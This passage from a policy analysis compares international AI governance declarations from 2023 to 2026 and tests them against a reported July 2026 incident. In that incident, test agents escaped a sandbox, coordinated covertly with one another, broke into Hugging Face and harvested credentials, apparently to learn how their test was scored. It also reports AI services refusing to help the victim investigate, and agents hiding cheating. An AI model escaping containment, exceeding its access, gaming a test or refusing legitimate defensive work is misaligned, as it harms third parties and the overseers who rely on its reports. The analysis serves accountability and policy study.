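If both governments meant what they reportedly said, France could not have satisfied them both by making the text stronger or weaker. Suppose E refuses to sign anything below 3 because it considers a weaker text worthless, while A still refuses anything above 1. No level suits both, and a host who settles on 2 loses both, which is roughly what happened to France.

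There is reason to doubt Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the United States declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". Downing Street denied following Washington. But a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance and refers only to "potential security aspects". A government that refused the Paris text for being too thin should have refused this one too. Perhaps ministers had lowered their standards, or American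 participation mattered more to them than they admitted.

The United States also signed in New Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. The Paris Statement refers to the United Nations and uses the words "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable". None of these appears in the New Delhi declaration, which instead mentions respect for "national sovereignty". Omitting them removed most of the reported American objections, whether or not India did so to please Washington. Brookings (2026) concluded that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

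Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that the New Delhi declaration drew broad support by design. Its commons, playbooks and principles create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, so governments with very different policies could all sign it without changing those policies.

### Other explanations for the missing content

The host's agenda explains much of what happened in Paris. eTrade for all defended the result as a deliberate reduction in ambition, visible in the choice to call the text a "statement" rather than a "declaration". On this view, the risk thresholds are missing because France never wanted them, not because negotiators removed them. But a host's preferences cannot explain why texts are also vague about the projects the host favours. Italy's complaint was about the French AI platform, which France had good reason to describe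 well. The details were probably missing because the organisers had not worked them out yet.

Technical uncertainty is another plausible cause. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* noted in 2024 that safety institutes would need agreed risk thresholds, as well as standards for testing models and verifying safeguards. Governments cannot include a threshold in a declaration if no expert has produced one, but that hardly justifies leaving out everything else. Ministers can name an office, set a date for its report and decide who reads it without knowing how to measure dangerous capabilities. They could also have set a date for experts to propose the missing definitions, as they did in Seoul.

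Governments may also leave details to specialists on purpose, which is often sensible. In Seoul, leaders handed part of the work to their safety institutes, which Brookings considered the most concrete result of the process up to then. Full delegation gives a named body a specific decision to make by a deadline. The Seoul annex fell between that and a general call for cooperation, because it named a group of institutes but set no deadline. Governments dropped the institutes from the Paris text, so delegation cannot explain why the later declarations have so little operational content.

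Competition between states probably makes each of them less willing to accept strict rules, since a government that hopes to attract developers or stay ahead of a rival has less reason to agree to them. CSIS described the Paris summit as a sign that AI had become a source of geopolitical rivalry. In the five-state example, competition may be why A's limit is 1 rather than 4, and the unanimity requirement then imposes that limit on the other four states.

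However, competition affects some promises much more than others. Publishing an annual list of government safety tests would reveal little to foreign companies, yet no declaration promises to do it. The shortage of time, and of anyone assigned to write a proposal, seems to explain this omission better than rivalry does.

Group size also matters, though less than one might expect. Each additional state with a veto can only narrow the range of possible agreements or leave it unchanged. But the Seoul Declaration had 11 signatories and still contained no deadline or check. Smaller groups of countries published their own declarations in autumn 2026, which are a better test of whether fewer signatories can agree on more.

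The evidence best supports a combination of these causes. Hosts chose the subjects and, at least in New Delhi, aimed for as many signatures as possible. Consensus limited how demanding the text could be, and competition lowered that limit. The short schedule made it harder to work out details that nobody opposed. The deletion of a monitoring promise in Paris is the only documented case of negotiators replacing a check with a weaker phrase, and the government responsible is unknown.

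### Can governments tighten a vague text later?

Defenders of vague declarations reply that these texts are only a beginning. In the UN climate convention of 1992, rich countries accepted a loose aim of limiting their emissions. Five years later, the Kyoto Protocol set numerical limits for many of them. A vague first text can bring states into the same process, let them build trust and give scientists time to work out the numbers. This seemed to be happening with AI between Bletchley and Seoul, as governments described the dangers more specifically.

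But the climate negotiators had a standing treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings. If they failed to agree on something new, the old text remained in force. Hovi and Sprinz argue that when states need unanimity to change an existing rule, the state that most wants to keep the rule can protect it. Their example is the UN sanctions on Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked the sanctions at the start, but once they were in place, any of them could block their removal.

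The AI summits lack this protection because each host starts a new text. A government that valued the Seoul plan for thresholds could not veto its omission in Paris, since France wasn't amending the Seoul statement. It could only ask France to include the plan in the new draft, or refuse to sign. The reluctant governments therefore have the advantage at every summit, even on matters that seemed settled at the previous one.

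Kyoto also shows that making a text stricter can mean losing a major participant. The protocol entered into force without the United States, then the largest emitter, so the stricter rule did not cover it. The Swiss hosts could face a similar choice between a stricter text and wider participation in Geneva in 2027. They could make a stricter text easier to achieve by attaching the unfinished Seoul work to the new declaration as a starting text, so that any government that wanted to drop it would have to propose deleting it.

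## Declarations by smaller groups of countries in autumn 2026

Two groups of governments published declarations on frontier models in autumn 2026, outside the summit series. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call for Control). On 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron, a smaller group of governments and several AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security (the Paris Call), which is separate from the Paris Statement of 2025.

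The United States and China signed neither declaration. These smaller groups should have been able to include thresholds, deadlines and checks if the summit declarations left them out only because every government had to agree.

### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland began the initiative, and their leaders are listed first in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The declaration is only about 250 words. The leaders warn that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They were probably referring to incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

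The leaders want companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

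"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the declaration, but the leaders address it to companies. A company can require tests of itself and drop the requirement the following year. Only governments can make testing compulsory for every developer. The signatories lead governments and may well favour such laws, but none promised to propose one.

The proposed institution also depends on work that nobody has finished. If tests showed that a new model could copy itself onto outside computers despite its developer's controls, someone would have to define how much of this ability is too much and confirm the test result before the institution could convene states. The work on thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul has produced nothing public. The leaders do not say who would set the thresholds, what states could decide once they met, or whether the developer would have to wait for them. They also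 ask very little of UN members, who would only have to "explore" the proposal.

The Call for Control is far more direct about danger than the New Delhi declaration. Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore endorsed both within seven months. These four would probably have accepted stronger language in New Delhi, although the incidents of the summer may have changed their minds.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

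Two days later, the UN Security Council discussed the same subject. France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called the meeting. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report for the technology news site The Next Web. The speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

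Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He called for governments to license frontier AI and rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying, "The race is not a law of nature." China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) that he also asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

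Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could warn each other of new threats. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter for global security. Verification is the most demanding of these requests because checking a rival's promise requires some access to the rival's models or computers.

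Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to share full records of what their agents did. But he warned against fear-based accounts of AI and argued for open-source tools to keep control from ending up with a few companies or countries.

Executives rarely ask the Security Council for rules on their own products. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect such warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He heads a non-profit research organisation and asked for much the same incident reporting as Altman and Amodei. An established company might welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, but that motive would not explain his request.

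The United States rejected any new international structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, also records his warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His remarks were consistent with what he had said in New Delhi.

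China supported international governance, provided the UN led it. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted a broadly agreed global framework soon and more say for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026, in Chinese). He also called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology and forcing countries to take sides. He named no country, and the complaint fits American technology policy better than the Call for Control, whose signatories include Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa. The signatories also addressed their proposal for a new institution to all UN members, so China's preference for the UN does not by itself explain why it did not sign.

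According to the Chinese report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls and international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. An intergovernmental process would rule out an agreement that companies sign alongside governments. The United States, China and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a binding resolution on frontier models looked very unlikely after this meeting.

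The United States and China were more flexible with each other. Three days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, Wu reports in the Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave few details. The deal matches the position that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described in June. He opposed international frameworks for AI but saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

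### What the Paris Call's signatories promised

Macron's meeting took place at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. About 50 people took part in person or by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. The declaration is much longer than the Call for Control and uses firmer verbs than the summit declarations. Signatories "commit" or "are committed" to something nine times. The table lists the main passages and the words that limit them.

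| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Governments, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Publication | All signatories | Publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | "non-sensitive"; the repository "could encompass" test methods and results |
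| Safety standards | All signatories | Ensure strict compliance, under the oversight of national authorities | Only standards "established or recognized" by those authorities |
| Disclosure | Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and risks | "known" risks |
| Outside testing | Developers | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
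| Shutdown | Developers | Put mechanisms in place to shut models down, including during training and internal use | "within their control"; "e.g. restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" |
| Company governance | Developers | Set up clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight | "working on" |
| Liability | Governments | Recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage | "recognize the need" |
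| Incident reporting | All signatories | Share timely information on serious incidents and warning signs | "recognize the value of"; "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Offer secure and confidential channels for raising concerns, without retaliation | "systemic risks"; "on reasonable grounds" |

The sentence on outside testing contains both "where appropriate" and "as appropriate", which appear nowhere else in the text. Its final qualification, "consistent with existing practices", weakens it even more. Developers can carry on as before even if they have never invited outside evaluators, because they can call that their existing practice.

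The Call for Control, issued seven weeks earlier, was much stricter. It asked for mandatory tests with sufficient access for evaluators. Five countries signed both declarations. The Paris Call's wording is probably softer partly because companies signed it, so it had to be acceptable to the firms being tested. France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which all have their own AI developers, had also joined by the next day. The Paris Call's signatories were also making promises themselves, which is harder than making demands of others, as the Call for Control did in September.

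The shutdown promise is the most useful of the company pledges because it applies before release. Developers run new models on their own computers for months before customers see them, and the July break-in began during an internal test. Limiting the promise to operations "within their control" is reasonable, since a developer cannot switch off a copy that somebody else has downloaded. However, the companies did not say what would make them use the mechanism, so a firm could build one, see a model misbehave in training and leave it running without breaking the promise. The list of examples also includes "restrictions", so a firm that could limit a model's internet access but could not shut it down might claim to comply. Altman's principle that companies should not build systems without strong evidence of safety is also missing, although OpenAI signed.

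The promise of strict compliance with safety standards adds little where a national authority has set standards and can enforce them, because companies have to comply anyway. It also requires nothing of them if no authority has set or recognised any standards. The promise would matter most if an authority recognised a voluntary standard and the companies then treated it as binding.

The heading on incidents announces a commitment to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the signatories only recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. They give no deadline for a report and name nobody to receive it. Incident reporting was probably the easiest subject to be definite about, since Bengio, Altman and Amodei had all asked the Security Council for it and even the United States and China had agreed on a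 channel for it.

The promise of whistleblower channels is clearer, because an employee in Norway or Canada will be able to check whether the government offers a confidential way to report a dangerous AI project and whether the law protects people who use it. But the governments set no date. The channels would also do little for employees in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, unless foreign governments accept their reports and can protect them from American employers.

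### Who signed and who stayed out

The number of signatories depends on the list and the date. The Finnish copy of the Call for Control has 22 names, including the president of the European Commission. The other 21 represent 20 countries, because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps by counting Finland twice.

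The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies, and four research and civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero. The Dutch page, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments, but it lists only nine companies and no civil society groups. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and it is unclear whether the company withdrew or was left out by mistake. The Dutch page has the more recent list of governments, and the declaration remains open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page.

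| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Signed both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Signed only the Call for Control | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Signed only the Paris Call | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
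| On neither list | Among others, the United States, China, India, South Korea, Brazil and Switzerland |

None of the four countries that have hosted an AI summit is on the September list. In France, Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned the country's absence in its headline. Switzerland, which will host the Geneva summit in 2027, is on neither list.

The companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). No Chinese company is on either list. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

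France partly got around the problem of a reluctant government by inviting companies. The White House could keep the United States out of the declaration, but it did not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft from signing for themselves. Their signatures cover far more frontier development than those of the nine governments. But a company's promise is easier to withdraw than a government's, because a new chief executive can drop it without consulting a parliament or explaining it to voters.

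This time Britain signed and the United States did not, which is some evidence against the suspicion that Britain follows the United States on such texts. The Paris Call also covers frontier risks much more fully than the Paris Statement did, so Britain's stated reasons for refusing to sign that statement seem somewhat more sincere.

The published copies also differ slightly in wording. The Canadian page lists "transparency, incident reporting and risk management" as areas where signatories want immediate results. The Dutch copy and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "and verification". If the Canadian page reproduces an earlier draft, someone strengthened the declaration late, the opposite of what happened to the monitoring promise in 2025. But no later passage assigns the verification to anyone.

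### How the two declarations score

Both declarations include tasks for companies, so the table has separate scores for companies and governments, based on the same standard used for the summit declarations. In the Call for Control, these tasks are requests because no company signed it.

| Question | Call for Control: governments | Call for Control: companies | Paris Call: governments | Paris Call: companies |
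|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Partly: governments, regional organisations and UN members | Partly: companies in general | Partly: signatories together | Yes: each developer that signed |
| What they do | Yes: share incident reports, explore an institution | Yes: test models before deployment | Yes: offer whistleblower channels | Yes: install shutdown mechanisms |
| At what threshold | No | No | No | No |
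| By when | No | Partly: before deployment | No | No |
| Who checks | No | Partly: independent evaluators | No | Partly: national authorities and independent evaluators |
| What follows a failure | No | No | No | No |

In both declarations, the tasks for companies score better than those for governments. The governments described outside checks on developers but none on themselves. The institution in the Call for Control might one day verify what states do, but for now the leaders only want UN members to explore the idea.

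The "Yes" for who acts in the last column is slightly generous, because the shutdown promise applies to "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories did not define. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly qualify. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people built, and Synthesia makes video-generation software, so either could argue that the promise doesn't apply to it.

Both declarations are more specific than the one from New Delhi, but neither is clearly better than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which named two capabilities and set a deadline for proposals on thresholds. The smaller groups of 2026 had more evidence of danger and fewer governments to satisfy, yet they set neither a threshold nor a date. The need for consensus among many countries therefore cannot be the only reason declarations omit such details. Haste is a likely reason the Call for Control omitted them, since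 it came about two months after the July break-in. There was also no agreement yet on how to measure a threshold.

### Critics and defenders

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement. The report also points to the absence of shared risk limits. Both criticisms are correct. A company that ignores the declaration faces no penalty beyond embarrassment, and two companies could keep their promises while setting very different limits on what their models may do.

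Macron defended the result as a shared effort. He wrote after the meeting that AI posed real risks to collective security and that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) gave a similar account. Macron's claim goes further than what the signatories agreed to. They may keep sensitive findings secret, and the companies accept independent evaluation only where appropriate. "Everyone" is also an exaggeration, because Bessent took part but his government did not sign.

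A better defence of the Paris Call is that it gives critics a specific commitment to cite. Before it, a journalist or employee who learned that a company had no means of stopping a model in training could only call the company careless. Now, if the company signed, they can say it broke its word and quote the relevant sentence. The same applies to a government that offers whistleblowers no safe channel. Such pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and least on those that did not sign.

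### Britain's plan for the G20

The British government wants to take the subject to the G20, a forum of major economies that it will lead in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which signed either of the autumn declarations. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that AI companies themselves were saying that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. According to ABC News, he promised to make control of AI central to the G20's discussions and to seek a single set of global standards. Stanciuc reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement. The plan was still in place after the Paris meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), a report from 9 November.

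As host, Britain can write the first draft, but the G20 also works by consensus. In September, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold's Semafor commentary *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). China has not moved towards the smaller groups either. At a Security Council debate on 24 November, Fu Cong again called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and warned against "inciting bloc confrontation", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

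A narrower British proposal would have a better chance at the G20. The United States and China have already accepted the idea of a channel between them for AI incidents, and the signatories of both autumn declarations want more reporting. The G20 could agree on what counts as a serious incident, which office in each country receives the report, and how many hours a government has to pass it on, all of which the Paris Call left open. That would still fall well short of Miliband's single set of standards.

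## How the declarations deal with autonomous AI agents

The five summit texts and the two declarations of autumn 2026 hardly mention AI agents. The word "agent" never appears, and "agentic" appears only once, in the statement that ministers adopted in Seoul in May 2024. However, four of the seven texts refer to autonomy, human oversight or the control of AI systems, which can cover agents without naming them.

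### What governments need to settle

Suppose a hotel chain in Portugal uses an AI agent to reduce its laundry costs. An Irish software firm sells the agent, and an American company developed the model behind it. While comparing prices, the agent finds a password in a public file, uses it to log in to a Moroccan laundry's customer system, and accidentally deletes a week of orders.

The laundry first has to identify the agent. Its records show a login from a rented server, but not whether a person or a program was responsible. If the laundry traces the agent to the hotel chain, it still has to find out whose authority the agent was acting under. The hotel manager had asked for lower prices and knew nothing about a password. Someone should also have decided beforehand what the agent could do without approval. Reading public price lists is harmless, but entering a private system or signing a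 contract may not be.

If the laundry wants compensation, a court may have to decide which of three foreign companies is liable. Other laundries might need a warning, but the hotel may not know anything went wrong. Someone also has to stop the agent. The hotel, the software firm and the model's developer might each be able to, but a Moroccan official has no obvious power to order any of them to do it.

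Governments would help the laundry by settling any question of the agent's identity, its authority, the need for approval, liability, notification or shutdown, but not by warning that AI systems may escape human control.

### The wording from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Text | Wording on agents, autonomy, control or human oversight | Practical question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | "issues of control"; "appropriate human oversight" | None |
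| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | None | None |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | "evade human oversight"; "autonomous replication and adaptation"; "highly advanced agentic capabilities" | None |
| February 2025 | Paris Statement | None | None |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | None | None |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | "human direction, oversight and control" | Notification, in part: governments should share reports of serious incidents |
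| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | "growing autonomy"; "loss of control"; "AI control incidents" | Shutdown, in part: developers promise to be able to stop models within their control |

The Bletchley Declaration names two broad sources of danger: deliberate misuse and problems of control. It connects control to "alignment with human intent", which roughly means whether a system does what people want. It also lists human oversight among ten issues to address, but does not explain who should oversee what.

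The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit went furthest in describing the danger. In their statement, they recognised that a model might have the "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. Propensity matters because a model that could copy itself onto other computers is less worrying if it never tries. The ministers also wanted more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", and acknowledged that companies needed safeguards "such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight".

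The ministers were worried about models that copy or adapt themselves "without explicit human approval or permission", which suggests that a person should approve such acts. But they described this only as a risk, and did not require anyone to obtain approval or say who could give it. The UK Government listed evasion of oversight among the capabilities that the planned shared thresholds might cover, so the plan could have produced the first international definition of when an agent is too hard to control.

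The declarations then omitted the subject for more than two years. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris Statement has nothing on autonomy, control or human oversight, and neither does the declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted in New Delhi. The UK Government's copy of the Seoul Declaration also lacks such wording, so the ministers' passage is the only one on the subject in the summit texts.

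The September 2026 Call for Control states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is the firmest sentence on the subject in the seven texts, but it does not specify which human should be in control. The hotel manager in the example directed the agent in the sense that she gave it a goal, but she was not overseeing it when it used the password, and she may not have had the technical means to stop it.

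The Paris Call uses the phrase "growing autonomy" in a passage about testing. In the copy published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, with particular attention to misuse and to the risks of autonomy and misalignment. Evaluators could use such a framework to find out whether a model tends to exceed its instructions, but it would not specify which instructions a company may give or which actions need approval.

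### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of these declarations. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in the Fortune commentary *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) that the break-in exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy".

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer based on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to see the models' full abilities and relied on a sandbox, a closed test environment, to contain them. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, reached a computer with internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they collected passwords and access keys.

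Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced the agents were its own. It said it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure and had neither ordered nor foreseen the attack.

Hugging Face, the victim, also had trouble understanding what had happened. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to HSF Kramer, leading commercial AI services had refused to analyse the material because their safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one preparing one. Hugging Face instead used an openly downloadable model on its own servers.

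In August the evaluation organisation METR published a fuller account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had first said the agents were looking for the test's solutions, which they expected to find at Hugging Face.

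The number of agents makes questions of identity and authority harder to answer. OpenAI had set each agent a task, but no person had authorised hundreds of them to work together on an attack. An instruction to one agent doesn't explain what the group did. A rule requiring a person to approve each agent's task would not have addressed this unless it also covered communication between agents.

### What the declarations would have required

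By July 2026 the United States had endorsed every summit text except the Paris Statement. The two autumn texts came too late to apply to this incident, but they are worth testing against it because another company could have a similar accident.

| Text | OpenAI | Hugging Face | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Encouragement to be open about plans to monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities | Nothing specific | Cooperate on frontier risks and act "as appropriate" |
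| Seoul Declaration | Recognition of its "particular responsibility" as a developer | Nothing specific | Support safety institutes and research |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | Work with governments on safeguards, including human oversight | Nothing specific | Gather data on agentic models; promote outside evaluation |
| Paris Statement | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing: not a signatory |
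| New Delhi declaration | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Recognise the importance of secure AI |
| Call for Control | Request for testing before deployment and for outside evaluation | Nothing specific | Nothing: not a signatory |
| Paris Call | Be able to shut down models during internal use; disclose known risks | Recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents | Nothing: not a signatory |

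OpenAI could have met every request in the summit texts and still had the accident, partly because governments usually present testing as a way to prevent harm. The Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, calls for companies to test models before deployment. In July the test itself was the dangerous activity. HSF Kramer recommended that companies decide who may authorise weaker safeguards during a test, how to check the containment, and who should respond if something goes wrong. None of the seven declarations covers these points.

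The shutdown promise in the Paris Call would apply directly, because it covers models in internal use. But a company can switch off an agent only if it notices that something is wrong, and OpenAI says it did not notice until another company had announced the attack. In the Paris Call, developers "recognize the importance" of internal rules requiring real-time monitoring of new capabilities, but they do not promise to adopt such rules. The declaration also gives no outside authority the power to order a shutdown.

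Developers also acknowledge in the Paris Call that people may remove or circumvent a model's safeguards, for example through "abliteration", which alters a downloadable model so that it stops refusing requests. This passage is about what outsiders may do to a model after release, so it would not have helped in July, when the developer itself had reduced the safeguards for a legitimate test.

A notification rule could have shortened the five days between the two disclosures, but it could not have given Hugging Face an early warning, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. In the Paris Call, the companies only recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents, so OpenAI could take five days again without breaking its commitment. A clearer promise would be to contact an affected company within, say, 24 hours of finding that one's own agents were involved in an intrusion.

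OpenAI had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, which are more demanding than the governments' texts. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. These pledges apply before a model's release, but each company sets its own thresholds, so whether OpenAI should have stopped developing or deploying the July models depends on the thresholds it had set.

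No declaration provides for an investigation after an incident either. METR's investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The company could redact their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cases they noted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether their training had encouraged the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, and for now an outside investigator needs the company's cooperation to begin one.

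### Who is liable for what an agent does

Lawyers disagree less about Hugging Face's position than about OpenAI's. HSF Kramer explains that British and European data protection law defines a breach by its effects on personal data, so it doesn't matter whether the intruder was a person or an agent. Where the law applies, the victim normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, and its own security may come under scrutiny.

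Criminal liability is much less certain. The main offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI says that no one there had that intention. Another section covers "causing an act to be done", but a court would still have to find a person with the required knowledge and either intention or recklessness. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the law may have a gap, because it is unclear when carelessly releasing a system that can cause such harm is a crime. The commentary also finds that the reported acts would probably have violated the main US computer crime law if a human had carried them out.

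Compensation may be easier. An agent is not a legal person, so a court would have to look at the people and organisations around it. HSF Kramer thinks judges could apply ordinary rules on negligence and causation. They might also treat an agent somewhat like an employee, whose employer can be liable for wrongdoing at work even without knowing about it, but no court has settled this.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling agents "rogue" hides the company's role. They list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up building OpenAI's defence for it. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable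 result of inadequate safeguards.

Their warning also applies to the Call for Control. Its signatories describe "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" without mentioning the companies that designed those safeguards. Investigators still have to study the agents' behaviour to prevent a repetition, even if that behaviour excuses nobody. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses both the agents' behaviour and the choices people made, including difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way out and the coverage of safeguards during internal tests.

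The July case is a weak test of cross-border liability because both companies are based in the United States. If the victim had been a hospital in Kenya, it might have had to ask an American court to order OpenAI to hand over records, or sue in a Kenyan court whose judgment would be hard to enforce in California. In the Paris Call, governments "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including "where harm crosses borders", but this would not tell the hospital where to sue.

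### Where the rules for agents are being written

Singapore has published some of the most detailed government guidance on agents. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, give agents traceable identities, and decide when a person must approve an action. Organisations remain responsible for what their agents do. The hotel chain could have followed this advice and blocked its agent from any system for which the manager had not supplied a password. But the framework is voluntary, and it cannot settle a dispute between companies in four countries.

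In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. The agency also asked for comments on a paper about how organisations could identify agents and control their access. Companies could use Singapore's guidance as soon as it appeared, but the American standards still had to be developed, and standards usually take years to agree.

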